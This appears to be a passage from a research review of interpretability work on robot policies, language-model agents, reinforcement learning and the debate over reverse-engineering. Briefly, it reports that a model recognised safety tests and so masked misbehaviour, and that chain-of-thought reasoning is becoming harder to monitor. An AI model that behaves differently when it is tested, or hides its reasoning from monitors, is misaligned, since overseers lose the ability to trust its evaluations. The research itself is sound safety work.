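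In π0.5, this advantage disappeared. Removing a highly ranked feature from the action expert usually reduced success to almost zero, whether the ranking used timing or strength. Removing one from the vision-language model hardly changed the success rate. In both OpenVLA and π0.5's action expert, features chosen for one task were about as important for other tasks, so they probably help control the arm in general.

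Jin and colleagues also found two features in π0.5 that changed how high the robot lifted a bowl. Multiplying them by 1.5 raised the average lift by 6.1 and 7.2 centimetres, and the robot still succeeded in every trial. One came from a random sample, so finding it did not require the event ranking.

### Replaying one task's activations in another

Moving an object a few centimetres can make a robot policy fail. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, asked whether such policies find the object named in the instruction or repeat a movement towards a remembered place. They recorded a policy's activations while it performed task A. They then gave it the scene and instruction for task B, but at every timestep replaced some of its activations with the recorded ones:

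$$H_t^{B} \leftarrow H_t^{A}.$$

The override rate measures this effect. It is the share of resulting actions that were closer to the action from task A than to the one from task B, leaving out near-ties.

| Policy | Weights | Override rate | Success on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 1 billion | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 57.0% | 0.0% |
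| SmolVLA | 450 million | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Some of these rates depend heavily on the measure. Near-ties made up 60% of X-VLA's timesteps but only 0.3% of π0.5's. For GR00T, comparing the speed and direction of the robot's hand instead of its actions lowered the rate from 57.0% to 6.7%.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm. The recorded activations made the arm perform the wrong task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Random changes of the same size did so in 1 of 48 trials. When the researchers then moved task A's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials with recorded activations.

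They conclude that the policies store movements tied to absolute positions. That reasonably describes the activations they replaced, but it is less informative about how the policy normally chooses its movements. In π0.5, they replaced activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which left little computation to adapt the movement to the new scene. One would therefore expect the arm to repeat the old movement, just as editing the Sokoban agent's next-action channels almost always changes its move. Without the replacement, the real arm went to the object's new position, so an earlier layer must have used the camera image to determine where the arm should go.

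SmolVLA provides better evidence about what each part does. Replacing activations in its action expert sent the arm to the wrong place, with an override rate of 78.6%. Replacing them in the vision-language model gave a rate of 25.6% and usually made the robot stall. Grant and colleagues infer that the vision-language model selects the goal and the action expert turns it into coordinates.

### Whether robot policies use their instructions

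Grant and colleagues also removed or changed the instructions. Without an instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on tasks where the scene makes the goal fairly clear, and from 92.6% to 5.8% on tasks where the same scene allows several goals. When the instruction told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. Linear probes could still identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy in every policy that takes instructions, so the policies often failed to act on information they contained.

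Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for where instructions affect the action experts of π0.5 and a newer version of GR00T. They altered the instructions for 10,000 timesteps from recorded demonstrations by using synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions such as left and right, naming an object that was not in the scene, or deleting the instruction. Naming an absent object had little effect on either policy, and in GR00T the effect was about the same as that of using a synonym.

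These results come from attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would find. When Wulff and Cangelosi checked the estimates against real patches, the correlation was 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimate had the wrong sign. Attribution graphs also rely on gradients, so they need the same check.

The scores also cannot distinguish a policy that follows an altered instruction from one that is confused by it, because Wulff and Cangelosi compared each action with the original demonstration. If the altered instruction asks for the right plate instead of the left one, both policies will depart from the demonstration. The study therefore shows that directions influence the action, but not that the policies follow them correctly. Running the policies in a closed loop could show whether they do.

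### What replaces the hidden state in a language-model agent

A language model running as an agent works on one growing text, which contains the task, the model's written reasoning, its commands to tools such as a search engine, and the results that the tools return. The model reads this text through keys and values stored for every token at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, stores 65,536 numbers per token this way, or about 6.6 billion for a task of 100,000 tokens, compared with 19,200 in the Sokoban agent's whole recurrent memory.

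The model could recompute all these numbers from the text, so the text is a complete record of the agent's past. But the text does not show which parts the model used or how.

Written reasoning also gives the model more steps of computation. Information moves only upwards through the layers, so a result that first appears in layer 30 is available only to the layers above it, even when the model processes later tokens. To use that result in the lower layers, the model has to write it down and read it back. In the DRC, the connection from the top layer to the bottom layer similarly lets lower layers use results from higher ones.

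When an agent uses tools, its earlier actions can affect later ones through the environment. For example, it can edit a file and read it later, or save notes in a file and read them after the original text has dropped out of its record. An account of the network alone would miss this connection.

A reader can follow an agent's written reasoning and tool results, but a growing share of its computation may not appear in the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

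### Tracing influence across tokens and turns

Arora and colleagues measured how far influence travels between tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer and traced what had activated them. The eight preceding tokens explained the neurons well only in the first three layers. A neuron's effects can also appear much later in the text. In more than half of cases, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to an output was at an earlier token than the one where the model produced it. A description based only on the words around a neuron's activity can therefore miss both its causes and its effects.

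These texts were at most 128 tokens long, whereas an agent's task may run to many thousands. Analysing larger units is one way to make long texts manageable. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes preliminary work on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, which use a whole turn of a conversation as the unit. But averaging can destroy information about order. When Grant and colleagues averaged features over π0.5's 50 action tokens and rebuilt the activations from the average, the model's success rate was 3%, compared with 81% when they rebuilt each token separately. SmolVLA did about equally well with both methods, so the effect of averaging depends on the network.

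Influence across turns also passes through other agents and tools. Lorè and colleagues found that messages in repeated games had much smaller effects in replayed histories than in live play. An attribution graph of one reply would miss this accumulated influence because it treats the preceding text as fixed.

### What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

Language models first learn to predict text, and many are later trained with reinforcement learning. To find out what the second stage changes, researchers need to compare the same features before and after it. Feature numbering in sparse autoencoders is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one may be unrelated to feature 12 in another that was trained separately.

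Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solved this by training one sparse autoencoder on activations from all stages of training. They applied it to a model with 1.5 billion weights, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, as it learned to solve mathematics problems. For each feature $f$, they measured the change in its average activation from the start of reinforcement learning to the end:

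$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0).$$

About ten features accounted for most of the change, which was largest in the late layers. The features that became stronger responded mainly to arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and the start of new steps. Some that became weaker responded to the objects and units in the problem.

Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model without any reinforcement learning. They counted an answer as correct only if it was right and in the required format.

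| Model | Correct answer in the required format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Original with the features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the whole improvement on this test, although the paper's abstract gives the share as around 80%. Accuracy changed much less when the researchers ignored the format. Early training had therefore mostly taught the model to present answers it could already find. The researchers also examined 29 problems that a related model solved only after reinforcement learning. The original model solved each of them at least once in 64 attempts.

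Training for another 2,000 steps had a larger effect, raising accuracy regardless of format from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also found a small set of features that the model needed for arithmetic reasoning. Removing them greatly reduced its accuracy, but adding them to the original model recovered little of the improvement. Du and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on a computation that continues over many tokens, which adding a fixed vector cannot reproduce.

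A shared set of features makes it easy to measure changes in how strongly each feature activates. But average activations may stay the same even if training changes how features affect each other or something in the reconstruction error. The results also may not apply to models that learn to act over many turns, because this model solved self-contained problems without tools.

### The dispute over full reverse-engineering

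Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain large networks completely. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued that goal by breaking models into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that the team had substantially shifted its priorities over the past year toward research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that written reasoning is becoming a less useful way to monitor models, and that there is a growing need to investigate why models have misbehaved.

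Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has produced useful results even with very incomplete understanding, while near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach. They recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, then using the simplest method that works.

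Their main example is a safety test of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misbehaviour was 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the problem without a full account of the model.

Nanda and colleagues also draw on their own work with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving the balance between accurate reconstruction and few active features, but it was unclear what a better score meant for understanding a model. They learned more from practical tests. They had predicted that classifiers built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this proved mostly false. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things the researchers had not thought to look for. In OpenVLA, near-perfect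 reconstruction led to complete failure, which supports their distrust of reconstruction scores.

They don't claim that full reverse-engineering is impossible or that everyone should stop trying. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for continuing, on the grounds that knowing a network's mechanism makes it much easier to work out what the network is doing. It also cites progress with circuit sparsity, which means training networks with few connections so that their circuits are simpler. The Sokoban work gives some support to the first point, because knowing that paths fade as they grow led researchers to a change that let the agent solve larger levels. But their account of the agent was incomplete, so the example supports tracing a mechanism more than it supports tracing all of them.

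Other critics worry that the pragmatic approach will discourage valuable research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if methods must always compete with ones that use fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, researchers will keep only the work that scores well, whether or not it improves understanding. A commenter replying to Nanda and colleagues adds that scientists can rarely predict the uses of a major discovery, and gives Newton and Darwin as examples. Another commenter answers that most progress comes from small improvements.

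In October 2026, new results made the ambitious goal look more achievable. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that most neurons in large language models have understandable roles. *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of them have one main job. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL, in 2023, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a sample of 500.

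Goodfire also found that few neurons matter at any one moment. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. This is encouraging for tracing circuits, but the 2.9% is an average. A weak activation could still be decisive in a rare situation, and rare situations are often the ones that matter for safety.

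According to Hindustan Times, Nanda objects that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. A neuron could also have a different role in combination with others. Researchers labelled most of the Sokoban agent's channels, but they still don't know how it decides which box to push first.
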